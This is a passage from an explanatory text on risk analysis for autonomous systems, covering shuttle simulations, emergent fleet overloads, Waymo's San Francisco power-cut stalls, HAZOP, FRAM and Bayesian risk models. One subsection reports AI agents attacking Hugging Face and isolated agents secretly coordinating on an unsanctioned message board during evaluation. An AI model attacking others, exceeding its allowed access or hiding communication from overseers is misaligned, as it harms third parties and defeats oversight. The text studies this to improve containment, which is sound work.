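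What counts as "valid" still depends on the definition of a safe distance. Humeniuk and colleagues assume that an automated vehicle reacts within 0.2 seconds and that both cars can brake equally hard. For two cars travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), their formula gives a safe distance of 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 10 m. Drivers usually learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 50 m at that speed. If another driver cut in 11 m ahead and the cars crashed, the crash would count as the automated vehicle's fault under this rule, though many people would blame the other driver.

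Large language models could make it much easier to write scenarios. An engineer could type "a child runs out from behind a parked bus" and ask for a thousand variations in a format that the simulator accepts. Patel and colleagues describe how language models with structured prompts produced relevant safety goals, although people still had to check for inaccuracies. Generated scenarios would need similar checks. A model trained on existing text may mostly repeat situations that experts already know. A convincing description also does not show how probable a scenario is, and it could even make an impossible one harder to spot.

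There is some evidence that searches find real problems. In encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found cases in which ACAS X gave all three the same climb rate, so that they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the search had found a real flaw in the system's logic without access to its code. But the researchers judged many of the other failures they found extremely unlikely in practice. In some, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the system's advice. In others, an aircraft suddenly flew towards its neighbour, and the simulator left out the early warnings that make this less likely in reality.

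Only about 12% of the papers in the corner-case review address the difference between simulation and reality, and 60% have limitations in how well their results generalise or were validated. Shimanuki and colleagues also report that some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. A team using such a simulator cannot be sure that a failure will recur there or on the road.

The shuttle team should therefore treat a simulated failure as a lead to check. It can rerun the scenario several times, look for similar moments in the fleet's recordings, and then reproduce the scenario on a closed track with a dummy. The track test for the low-sun chain would require one sunny afternoon and a hose. Flaws in the software's logic, such as the rule that both sensors must agree, are the most likely to carry over to the real vehicle, because the simulator can run the same code. Failures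 that depend on how a camera responds to light, or how a pedestrian responds to a shuttle, carry over only if the simulator models these responses well.

The opposite error is harder to detect because a failure that the simulator cannot represent never appears in the results. Koren and colleagues modelled measurement errors as random noise in a pedestrian's position and speed. A simulator built that way does not model sunlight, so the shuttle team could not use it to discover that glare is the cause, however long they ran the search.

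## Finding risks that arise between systems

A stress test of one shuttle can show that it brakes too late for a pedestrian, but not what happens when fifty shuttles need help from the same two people at once. To find that kind of risk, a team has to examine what passes between the systems and what they share, such as staff, radio links and road space.

### What emergence means to a risk analyst

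Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* defines emergence as new collective properties that arise unexpectedly from the behaviour of a system's components. This is close to the strict sense of the word, in which the Tempe crash was not emergent. Axelsson and Kobetski's *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking* uses the looser sense, which does not require surprise.

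*Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a swarm of 20 small robots in Bristol, which engineers are developing to store and fetch people's belongings in a public cloakroom. An earlier risk analysis had found that the robots might gather in one place and block a fire exit, which could happen even if every robot was working perfectly. Winter and colleagues note that existing robot standards tend to treat safety as a property of the individual robot, so every robot in a swarm could meet the standards and the swarm could still trap people in a fire.

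Kaloudi and Li use a classification by Jochen Fromm, who distinguished four types of emergence by their feedback.

- In simple emergence, the parts affect the whole, but the whole does not act back on them. Fifty shuttles that all start charging at 11 p.m. may overload the depot's power supply.
- In weak emergence, the whole does act back on the parts. Stopped shuttles cause a traffic jam, and the jam stops more shuttles.
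- Multiple emergence involves many feedback loops on different time scales. A jam builds up in minutes, while pedestrians take months to learn that shuttles always give way.
- Strong emergence appears at a higher level of complexity, such as between systems that are themselves made up of systems.

Kaloudi and Li consider only simple and weak emergence predictable, "at least in principle", and limit their analysis to these two. This boundary is less useful in practice than it sounds. For example, a shuttle fleet, a city's traffic signals and a mobile network together form a system of systems, which would suggest strong emergence, but a single multiplication is enough to predict one of the most serious risks of combining them.

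### An overload in which nothing fails

Suppose each shuttle requests help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. Fifty shuttles then create 50 minutes of work an hour. The two assistants have 120 minutes between them, so they are busy 42% of the time. If requests arrive at random, roughly a quarter will come while both assistants are busy, but the wait will usually be short.

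Suppose something makes every shuttle request help ten times an hour. The assistants then face 500 minutes of work each hour with 120 minutes of capacity, and the backlog grows by 380 requests an hour, even though every shuttle, assistant and radio link is working as intended. The limit is 120 / 50 = 2.4 requests per shuttle per hour, so two and a half times the normal workload is enough to exceed it.

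The backlog cannot grow at that pace for long, because a shuttle that is already waiting makes no new requests. If each shuttle makes ten requests per hour of *driving*, the fleet settles at 12 moving shuttles, which together generate the 120 requests an hour that the assistants can answer. The other 38 stand still, with two connected to an assistant and 36 waiting for about 18 minutes each.

Hiring more people is an expensive solution. Nine assistants could handle ten requests per shuttle per hour, but on a normal day they would be busy only 9% of the time, so an average taken from normal days would not justify hiring them. Requests surge when they have a common cause, such as snow or a power cut, and a record of quiet months may not include such a day.

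### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

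Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. In all, the vehicles made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

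Waymo warns that this count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the vehicle needed help. The figure counts stops, almost two per vehicle, although SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand.

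The emergency services' records show how the backlog affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and stalled taxis blocked public transport in seven of the incidents. First responders recorded moving driverless vehicles themselves in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city believes its records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but it acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the taxis from that of the power cut.

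Two details in the city's records complicate Waymo's timeline. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo vehicle in the way. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides, but the taxis still had to get off the streets, probably through some of the same dark junctions.

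The power cut also affected the hotline that firefighters can call if a remote assistant is slow to move a taxi. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its answers on the hotline as well. An assessor who treated the two safeguards as independent and multiplied their probabilities of failure would therefore underestimate the chance of both failing together.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls were an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and the problem was addressed only after the mayor sent a text message.

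People outside the companies still cannot do this calculation for a real fleet. None of the seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey said how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo (2026) separately reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant, compared with 25 in the shuttle fleet. If every vehicle were driving and every request took a minute, the 70 assistants would reach their limit at 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. The true limit depends on how long requests take and how many vehicles are out at once.

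Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so its vehicles have more context and send fewer requests. This reduces the assistants' workload but also removes some checks, so an assessor would want to know whether collisions at dark junctions become more likely. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. KQED reports that a city supervisor has also asked about a later traffic breakdown involving Waymo, on 4 July 2026.

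### Applying guide words to messages

A HAZOP team can apply its guide words to the messages between machines as well as to the functions of one machine. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat tried this in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* on a quarry where driverless haulers collect rock from a crusher or a wheel loader and take it to a second crusher. A site management system tracks the machines, keeps them apart and gives the haulers their missions. The table shows four of the deviations.

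| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The wheel loader's position arrives too late | A hauler comes too close to another machine |
| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong mission or path | It enters an area where people are working |
| Other than | A mission goes to a different hauler | Injury or damage to a machine |
| More | The site system receives the same message twice | A hauler comes too close to a person or machine |

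Ul Muram and colleagues then built fault trees with the worst outcomes, such as an injury, as top events and traced them down to basic causes, such as a network outage or a wrong command. The trees show how an error in one machine can injure someone next to another. But some of the proposed remedies are weak. For a wrong mission caused by a wrong command, the worksheet lists an efficient networking protocol, which would still deliver the wrong command.

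For the shuttles, the team would apply the guide words to the message "request for help". With "late", they would find that a shuttle could be left waiting in a junction. "More" nearly covers the overload, but in the quarry study it means that a message repeats or reaches too many receivers, so the team would have to add "from too many senders at once". Even then, the worksheet has one row per message and does not show what happens when the waiting shuttle blocks the next one.

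Axelsson and Kobetski start from the larger system instead. Their method builds on the same control theory of accidents as STPA, and they tried it on trucks driving in a convoy. It considers only losses that result from the systems working together, because each system needs its own risk analysis anyway. The analyst writes each risk in a fixed form: a loss occurs if the system is in a hazardous state when a certain condition applies in its surroundings. For the shuttles, one risk would be "an ambulance arrives late if waiting shuttles block a junction when a power cut has darkened the signals".

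The result is a list of requirements for each member system. The shuttles would have to clear a junction before they wait for help, the shuttle operator would need spare assistants on call, and the city would have to report outages as they happen. But the operator has no authority over the city, so Axelsson and Kobetski include the organisations behind the systems in the model and treat risk management as a joint task. They also expect teams to repeat parts of the analysis as the member systems change.

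### Tracing normal variation with FRAM

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from work that goes well. The analyst first lists the functions that everyday operation needs, such as "cross a junction" or "answer a request", and describes each using six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "answer a request" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | what starts the function | a shuttle asks for help |
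| Output | what the function produces | "you may move" or "stay stopped" |
| Precondition | what must be true beforehand | the video link works |
| Resource | what the function uses | an assistant's attention |
| Control | what guides it | the operator's procedure |
| Time | limits on when or how long | the maximum waiting time |

Next, the analyst asks how the output of each function varies on ordinary days, mainly in timing and precision. An assistant may need thirty seconds to answer a request about a parked van and two minutes for one about a crowded junction. The analyst then couples the functions by matching the output of one to an aspect of another. "Cross a junction" produces requests, which are the input of "answer a request", and the answer is a precondition for the shuttle to move off. The analyst then looks for variations that could reinforce one another, which is the "resonance"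 in the method's name. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to dampen or monitor these variations.

In the shuttle example, the assistants can cope if either the number of requests or the time each one takes doubles, but not if both do. If requests double to two per shuttle per hour, or stay at one per hour but take two minutes each, the assistants have 100 minutes of work an hour. If both happen at once, they have 200 minutes of work and only 120 minutes in which to do it. A power cut could easily cause both, because dark signals prompt more requests and crowded junctions take longer to judge.

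Kaloudi and Li describe a mid-air collision over the Amazon, which was studied using FRAM, as an accident that arose from normal variation, without catastrophic equipment failure or human error. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because one aircraft's transponder was not transmitting before the collision, which disabled the automatic collision warnings. FRAM can still help explain why nobody noticed or corrected such a problem in time.

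FRAM does not calculate how far a disturbance will spread. The multiplication above is not part of the method, and a diagram with dozens of functions has far more couplings than an analyst can check by hand.

### Simulating the whole fleet

When feedback makes the outcome too hard to work out on paper, a team can use agent-based simulation. The team writes rules for each participant: a shuttle stops and sends a help request at an unlit traffic signal, an assistant takes the oldest request, and a driver behind a stopped shuttle waits or swerves around it. The program then runs all the participants together on a map of the streets, where their interactions may cause a traffic jam that nobody programmed.

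The shuttle team would mainly want to know how many further stalls each stalled shuttle causes on average. If the average is 0.5, ten initial stalls lead to about 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 in total. At 0.9, they lead to about 100, counting repeat stalls by the same vehicles. At 1 or above, the chain continues until no moving shuttles are left or someone intervenes. The average depends on the width of the streets, the spacing of the shuttles and the patience of other drivers, so the team has to simulate it for its own city. The team could also repeat the simulation with 50, 100 and 200 shuttles to find the size at which the fleet becomes unstable.

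Ul Muram and colleagues point to one such method, SimHAZAN, which explores what happens to a system of systems when one of its members behaves abnormally. They warn that a simulation study can produce thousands or even millions of run logs, each with tens of thousands of entries, which is more than an analyst can realistically read. The shuttle team could reduce this work by choosing a few measurements in advance, such as the longest wait and the number of blocked junctions, and reading the full log only for the worst runs.

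The rules are also assumptions. Winter and colleagues observe that much of the research on swarm risks is theoretical or based on simulation, so it misses many of the real-world conditions in which people and swarms interact. For example, a model of the shuttle fleet that left out the firefighters' hotline would never show the hotline overloading.

### Four methods on a swarm of drones

Kaloudi and Li compared four methods that cover both accidents and attacks. STPA-SafeSec extends STPA to security, and FMVEA does the same for FMEA. The other two are Bayesian networks and Terje Aven's "unified framework", which combines event trees and attack trees with an analysis of uncertainty. They tested the methods on an imagined swarm of drones in which an attacker feeds false data to the sensors. The drones then misjudge their own state and issue wrong commands, and the errors can spread from one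 drone to the next.

The criteria came from the International Risk Governance Council, which had listed twelve factors that help new risks emerge. Kaloudi and Li kept the seven they considered relevant to a technical system and dropped those about politics, economics and society. The table summarises their ratings.

| Factor | STPA-SafeSec | FMVEA | Bayesian network | Unified framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
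| Unknowns | no | no | yes | yes |
| Loss of safety margins through tight coupling | yes | no | no | no |
| Feedback that amplifies disturbances | yes | little | little | no |
| Changes over time | yes | little | little | little |
| Communication | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Information that some parts lack or hide | no | no | partly | partly |
| Malicious acts | partly | partly | partly | partly |

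No method covers all seven factors. STPA-SafeSec is the only one with good ratings for coupling, feedback and change, but it cannot express the analyst's uncertainty. Bayesian networks and the unified framework can, but they handle feedback poorly. Kaloudi and Li conclude that analysts could combine the methods, and that a new framework for emergent risks may be needed.

The ratings are their own judgement, based on other publications about each method. They did not carry out the four analyses on the swarm and compare the results, which they leave to future work. Some of the ratings are debatable. Under "communication", they mostly assess whether a method works top down or bottom up, so STPA-SafeSec gets only a partial rating even though its diagrams consist largely of commands and feedback between controllers. They also fault Bayesian networks for not capturing the likelihood of dependencies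 between components, although these networks are designed to represent dependence.

The comparison leaves out FRAM and agent-based simulation. For the shuttles, a team could use STPA or guide words for messages to identify which interactions matter, FRAM to see how they vary on ordinary days, and simulation for the few loops the team cannot work out by hand.

### Groups of software agents

Software agents can interact through channels that nobody intended to connect them. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, though people had first believed it was one or two. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages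 and files on an unsanctioned message board.

An assessment of single agents could easily have underestimated this. Suppose tests had shown that one agent in 1,000 would attempt such an attack on its own. Multiplying by 1,200 gives an expected 1.2 attackers, but this assumes that each agent decides independently. Once agents can read each other's messages, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. METR's numbers show that the agents acted as a group, which testing one agent at a time cannot detect. We cannot tell from these numbers how many agents would have attacked without the message board. That would require a comparison with agents that really were isolated.

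For a group of agents, the assessor therefore has to map the links that exist in practice as well as those in the design. Any file, log or database that one agent can write to and another can read is a possible link. If the shuttle operator used twenty agents to manage software updates, it would need to test all twenty together, with the shared files they would use in service. The test would also need stronger containment than a test of a single agent, because the agents in the July attack were being evaluated at the time.

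## Calculating risk with causal models

Once a team has its scenarios, it can use a causal model to estimate how likely each one is. A causal model is a diagram of what leads to what, with a probability for every step. Multiplying the probabilities is easier than representing causes that affect several steps at once, such as the power cut that overwhelmed both Waymo's remote assistants and its hotline.

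### Event trees

An event tree starts with one initiating event and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Fault trees can supply the probability that each safeguard fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of this combination to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

For the shuttles, the initiating event might be a pedestrian stepping into the road ahead. Suppose this happens 100 times a day across the fleet, or 36,500 times a year. Suppose the team has also dropped the rule from the low-sun example, so either sensor alone can trigger braking. The team multiplies the sensors' average miss rates and gets a probability of 0.00002 that both miss the pedestrian. It assumes that the brakes fail once in a million attempts and that the pedestrian fails to get out of the way one time in ten.

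| Sensors | Brakes | Pedestrian | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detect | work | | shuttle stops | 0.999979 |
| detect | fail | gets clear | near miss | 0.0000009 |
| detect | fail | does not get clear | collision | 0.0000001 |
| both miss | | gets clear | near miss | 0.000018 |
| both miss | | does not get clear | collision | 0.000002 |

The two collision rows add up to 0.0000021. Multiplied by 36,500, this gives about 0.077 collisions a year, or one every 13 years.

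### Two sensors in fog

That result is far too low, because fog affects both sensors. Suppose fog is present 5% of the time, with these miss rates:

| | In fog | In clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Lidar misses | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Both miss | 0.005 | 0.000001 |

The probability that both miss is the average of the bottom row, weighted by the weather:

0.05 × 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00025

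The team had averaged each sensor separately, getting 0.00595 for the camera and 0.00345 for the lidar, and then multiplied the averages to get 0.00002. The correct figure is about 12 times as high. Using it in the event tree changes the estimate from one collision every 13 years to one every 13 months.

This calculation is a small Bayesian network. Each node in such a network is a variable, here the weather, the camera and the lidar. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on its "parents", the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

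P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the shuttle, this is P(weather) × P(camera | weather) × P(lidar | weather). The saving is much larger in bigger networks. A table of every combination of the 30 yes-or-no conditions from the scenario search would need about a billion probabilities. A Bayesian network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 if no condition has more than three parents.

The team can also calculate from effects back to causes. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the probability of fog rises from 5% to 84%. If both sensors miss, it rises to 99.6%. The same calculation lets an operator update the model while the fleet is running.

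The network accounts only for the dependence that the team has drawn into it. Within each kind of weather, it still treats the sensors as independent. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out from behind a parked van that hides them from both sensors until it is too late. This adds 0.0001 to the probability that both miss, a hundred times as much as chance double misses in clear air contribute.

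### Adding people and software

Fault trees suit hardware that either works or fails, but they are less suited to a remote assistant, whose chance of making a mistake depends on workload, fatigue and training. Hybrid causal logic therefore combines three kinds of model. An event tree or similar diagram sets out the scenario, fault trees break equipment failures down into their causes, and a Bayesian network represents the people, organisation and surroundings.

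Suppose a shuttle has hit someone, and the operator allows it to move only after both a camera check and an assistant have confirmed that nobody is underneath. The event tree has a branch for each check, and a fault tree covers the camera's hardware. In the Bayesian network, the assistant overlooks a trapped person 1% of the time on a normal day and 20% of the time when other shuttles are waiting. A power cut could create that backlog and also turn off the street lights, which would make the camera check less reliable. The model therefore has to link the power cut to both branches.

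Software is the hardest cause to include. According to Morozov and colleagues, engineers follow strict guidelines when they design and test safety-critical software, and then assume in the risk assessment that it has no faults. Morozov and colleagues doubt this assumption will hold for the complex software of modern factories. They also note that software passes on data and timing errors from other components, even if its own code is correct.

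*Risk Analysis of Autonomous Ships* (2020) looks for ways to turn an STPA into a quantitative model. It assesses 35 methods and selects seven, including two general methods based on Bayesian networks. Almost all the applicable methods added information to the STPA, but combining their results in one model remained difficult.

### Where the probabilities come from

The numbers in the fog example could come from several sources, such as weather records. These records show how often there is fog, but the team needs to know what share of the pedestrians who step out do so in fog. That share may be below 5% if fewer people walk in bad weather.

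Tests can supply the miss rates. Suppose the team runs 100 trials in fog with a dummy, and the camera misses it 10 times and the lidar 5 times. The best estimates are 0.1 for the camera and 0.05 for the lidar, but a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 could reasonably produce the camera's result. The team should also count the trials in which both sensors miss. If the sensors fail independently in fog, the team should expect 0.5 double misses in 100 trials. Three double misses would suggest another common cause, such as the dummy's dark coat.

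No one can ethically test how often real pedestrians fail to get out of the way, so the team may have to ask experts for an estimate. The usual procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which each expert first independently gives an estimate and a written reason. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates in further rounds. Three rounds usually take three to four months. For one assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

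Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. The correlation between distance from the other guesses and width of range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. Even when experts agree, they may all be wrong.

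Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a plausible value for each uncertain number, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times. With the 100 trials above, about nine in ten results for the probability that both sensors miss would fall between 0.00009 and 0.0005. That corresponds to a range from one collision every three years to nearly two a year. The range reflects only the small number of trials, not the possibility that people are harder to detect than dummies or that the team overlooked the parked van.

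### Which guess matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows which numbers deserve more work. The simplest kind changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result.

| Change | Probability that the sensors fail to trigger braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00025 |
| Camera misses half as often in clear air | 0.00025 |
| Camera misses half as often in fog | 0.00013 |
| Fog is twice as common | 0.0005 |
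| A van hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from both sensors | 0.00035 |
| Shuttle brakes only if both sensors detect the pedestrian | 0.0091 |

The air is clear 95% of the time, but improving the camera in clear air makes almost no difference, so the team should run its next tests in fog. Changing the braking rule has the largest effect. Going back to the old rule would make the shuttle fail to brake about 36 times as often. An analysis that varied only the miss rates would not show this, because the rule is a design decision and not a probability.

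### A complete model

Autonomous ships and vehicles are difficult to model in full because there is little experience with them. In *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment*, Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues (2018) note that no accident databases existed for autonomous ships, and that existing data on collisions and groundings were hardly relevant. Tao and colleagues cite another 2018 review, which found that risk models for conventional ships cannot be applied directly to autonomous ones.

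Cybercrime at least has a record of past attacks. Murray and colleagues used it to build nine models of attacks in which criminals or states have help from AI. The models have the same basic structure as the shuttle example, with a frequency, a chain of conditional probabilities and a measure of damage:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

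One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It breaks an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Every step has to succeed, so the experts estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded:

P(success) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ is success in step i, and B is the hardest task the AI can solve on a cybersecurity benchmark. For example, an AI that can exploit a difficult flaw during a test might also help a criminal break into a real company.

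Murray and colleagues first used crime statistics, reports from security companies and case studies to estimate what the risk would be without useful help from AI. The nine experts then estimated how AI would change that risk. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The simulation drew all its values from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's high estimates stayed together.

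For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that played five different experts. One human expert checked its estimates. In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues also measured how much the spread of possible losses would change if they knew one factor exactly, and found that all the factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

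In the other two models, espionage by top-level attackers and ransomware against large companies, AI *reduced* the expected loss. The language model's explanation was that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. However, its estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which can lower the average even if the typical case stays the same. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one in ten chance of costing $100 million, the average is about $11 million. Leaving out the rare case reduces the average to $1 million. At least part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the estimation method.

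On the ransomware model that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the language model's. The risk models also leave out improvements in companies' defences and treat each step as a complete success or failure. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

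### Whether software has a failure probability

Leveson and other critics hold that software has no meaningful failure probability. Brake pads wear out, so a large number of them will fail at a measurable rate, but a program doesn't wear out. Given the same state and input, it normally does the same thing every time, and if that behavior is dangerous, the cause is a design error.

The shuttle's camera software receives different input on every foggy street, and it misses the pedestrian on a tenth of these streets. This miss rate is meaningful, and the team can measure it. It depends on both the software and its surroundings, so a new route or a software update can make it out of date.

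Leveson's argument is stronger for errors that nobody has found. Once Uber's engineers knew that their software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, they fixed the error and didn't need to estimate how often it would matter. Before the crash, they could only have assigned a probability to unknown design errors in general, with little evidence for any particular number.

Critics also argue that a precise result hides missing scenarios. The estimate of "one collision every 13 years" looked reassuring because the event tree left out fog. Montewka and colleagues add that a risk score looks the same whether it comes from long experience or largely from guesswork, so decision-makers do not see the uncertainty that comes with new technology.

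Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that someone still has to decide. The shuttle operator may be able to afford a better camera or a third assistant, but not both. STPA can show why each would help, but not which would prevent more injuries. Despite their criticism, Montewka and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers usually want to compare options and that a qualitative analysis does not let them do so.

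Defenders also prefer stating uncertainty to leaving it unstated, and the history of nuclear power gives them some support. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that experts recognised in 1966 that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were sufficiently improbable, which required numerical probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 drew intense criticism, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could challenge particular data and modelling choices. Critics cannot do this when a company publishes only its final number.

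Comparisons can also remain useful despite errors that would make an absolute figure useless. If the shuttles stopped running in fog, the probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian would fall about 250-fold. Even if the team had overestimated the camera's miss rate in fog by a factor of ten, that probability would still fall about 26-fold. But a missing scenario can make a comparison misleading too. If fifty shuttles all stop at once when fog arrives at rush hour, they may block an ambulance, and the event tree for pedestrians does not include this.

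Montewka and colleagues suggest adding a qualitative assessment of uncertainty to the numbers, or judging designs by relative changes in risk. Both suggestions would work for the shuttles. The team could use STPA to look for scenarios, use probabilities to choose between fixes, and state which numbers come from tests and which are guesses. The team would still not know how many design errors remain, even if the methods agreed. Montewka and colleagues report that STPA studies of autonomous ships reached results similar to quantitative ones where the two were comparable, but suggest that this may be because both relied on similar literature or experts.

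### Probabilistic risk assessment for general AI

Jackson and colleagues consider classical probabilistic risk assessment a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, unless it is significantly adapted, because it requires assessors to specify most failures in advance. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such modelling as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

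Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a general procedure. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, the tools it can access and the areas of society it could affect. For each, they look for harm that comes from the system's competence and harm that comes from its mistakes. They then trace a path from the system to the harm and estimate each step, for example:

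P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Assessors rarely have data for such steps, so they choose from nine bands of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything less likely than 1 in 10¹². A table combines the likelihood with one of six levels of severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty still accumulates along the path. If the likelihood of each of three steps could lie anywhere within a tenfold band, the product could vary by a factor of 1,000, and a single final band would greatly understate that uncertainty.

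The summary shows the highest risk level of any scenario in each group of capabilities. This prevents a long list of minor risks from diluting a serious one. But a group with one scenario at level 5 looks the same as a group with twenty, although twenty separate ways to cause the same harm are more dangerous than one.

There is little evidence so far that the procedure gives accurate results. Specialists from high-risk industries reviewed it and liked its structure, but their review did not test its estimates. In 2025, the accompanying workbook was still an alpha version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous validation is difficult for events that have never happened, and that another team might not reproduce the same risk levels. Reproducibility is easy to study by giving two teams the same system and comparing their answers.

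Other researchers favour Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes them for deciding when a risk has become intolerable, because assessors can start with expert estimates and revise them as observations come in. These networks need hundreds of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used a language model.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether such estimates are reliable. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for various AI agents, hid one result at a time and asked panels of simulated experts to predict it. With the two most advanced models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true value fell within their plausible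 range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Some of the high correlations are less impressive than they look. One benchmark includes three types of task, and predicting the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71, compared with about 0.95 overall. On all three benchmarks, the panels also depended heavily on knowing which agent they were judging. When the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden, the correlation within each type of task dropped to between −0.40 and 0.30. Lorenz and Fritz reasonably see this dependence as a sign that the panels use relevant evidence, but recognising a strong AI model is easier than estimating how many criminals will use it.

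The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic disagreement to an ambiguous question. Rewording the question produced consistent estimates, without the months it would have taken to reconvene a human panel.

None of these tests compares an estimated risk with the harm that occurred. Lorenz and Fritz explain that a single attack is consistent with a wide range of underlying probabilities, so its outcome is weak evidence for or against any one estimate. Murray and colleagues would ideally compare attackers who have AI help with attackers who do not. Such trials are expensive, cover only existing AI systems, and are impossible for some scenarios, such as a state's most capable hackers spying on a real target.

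## Estimating risk from operating data and simulation

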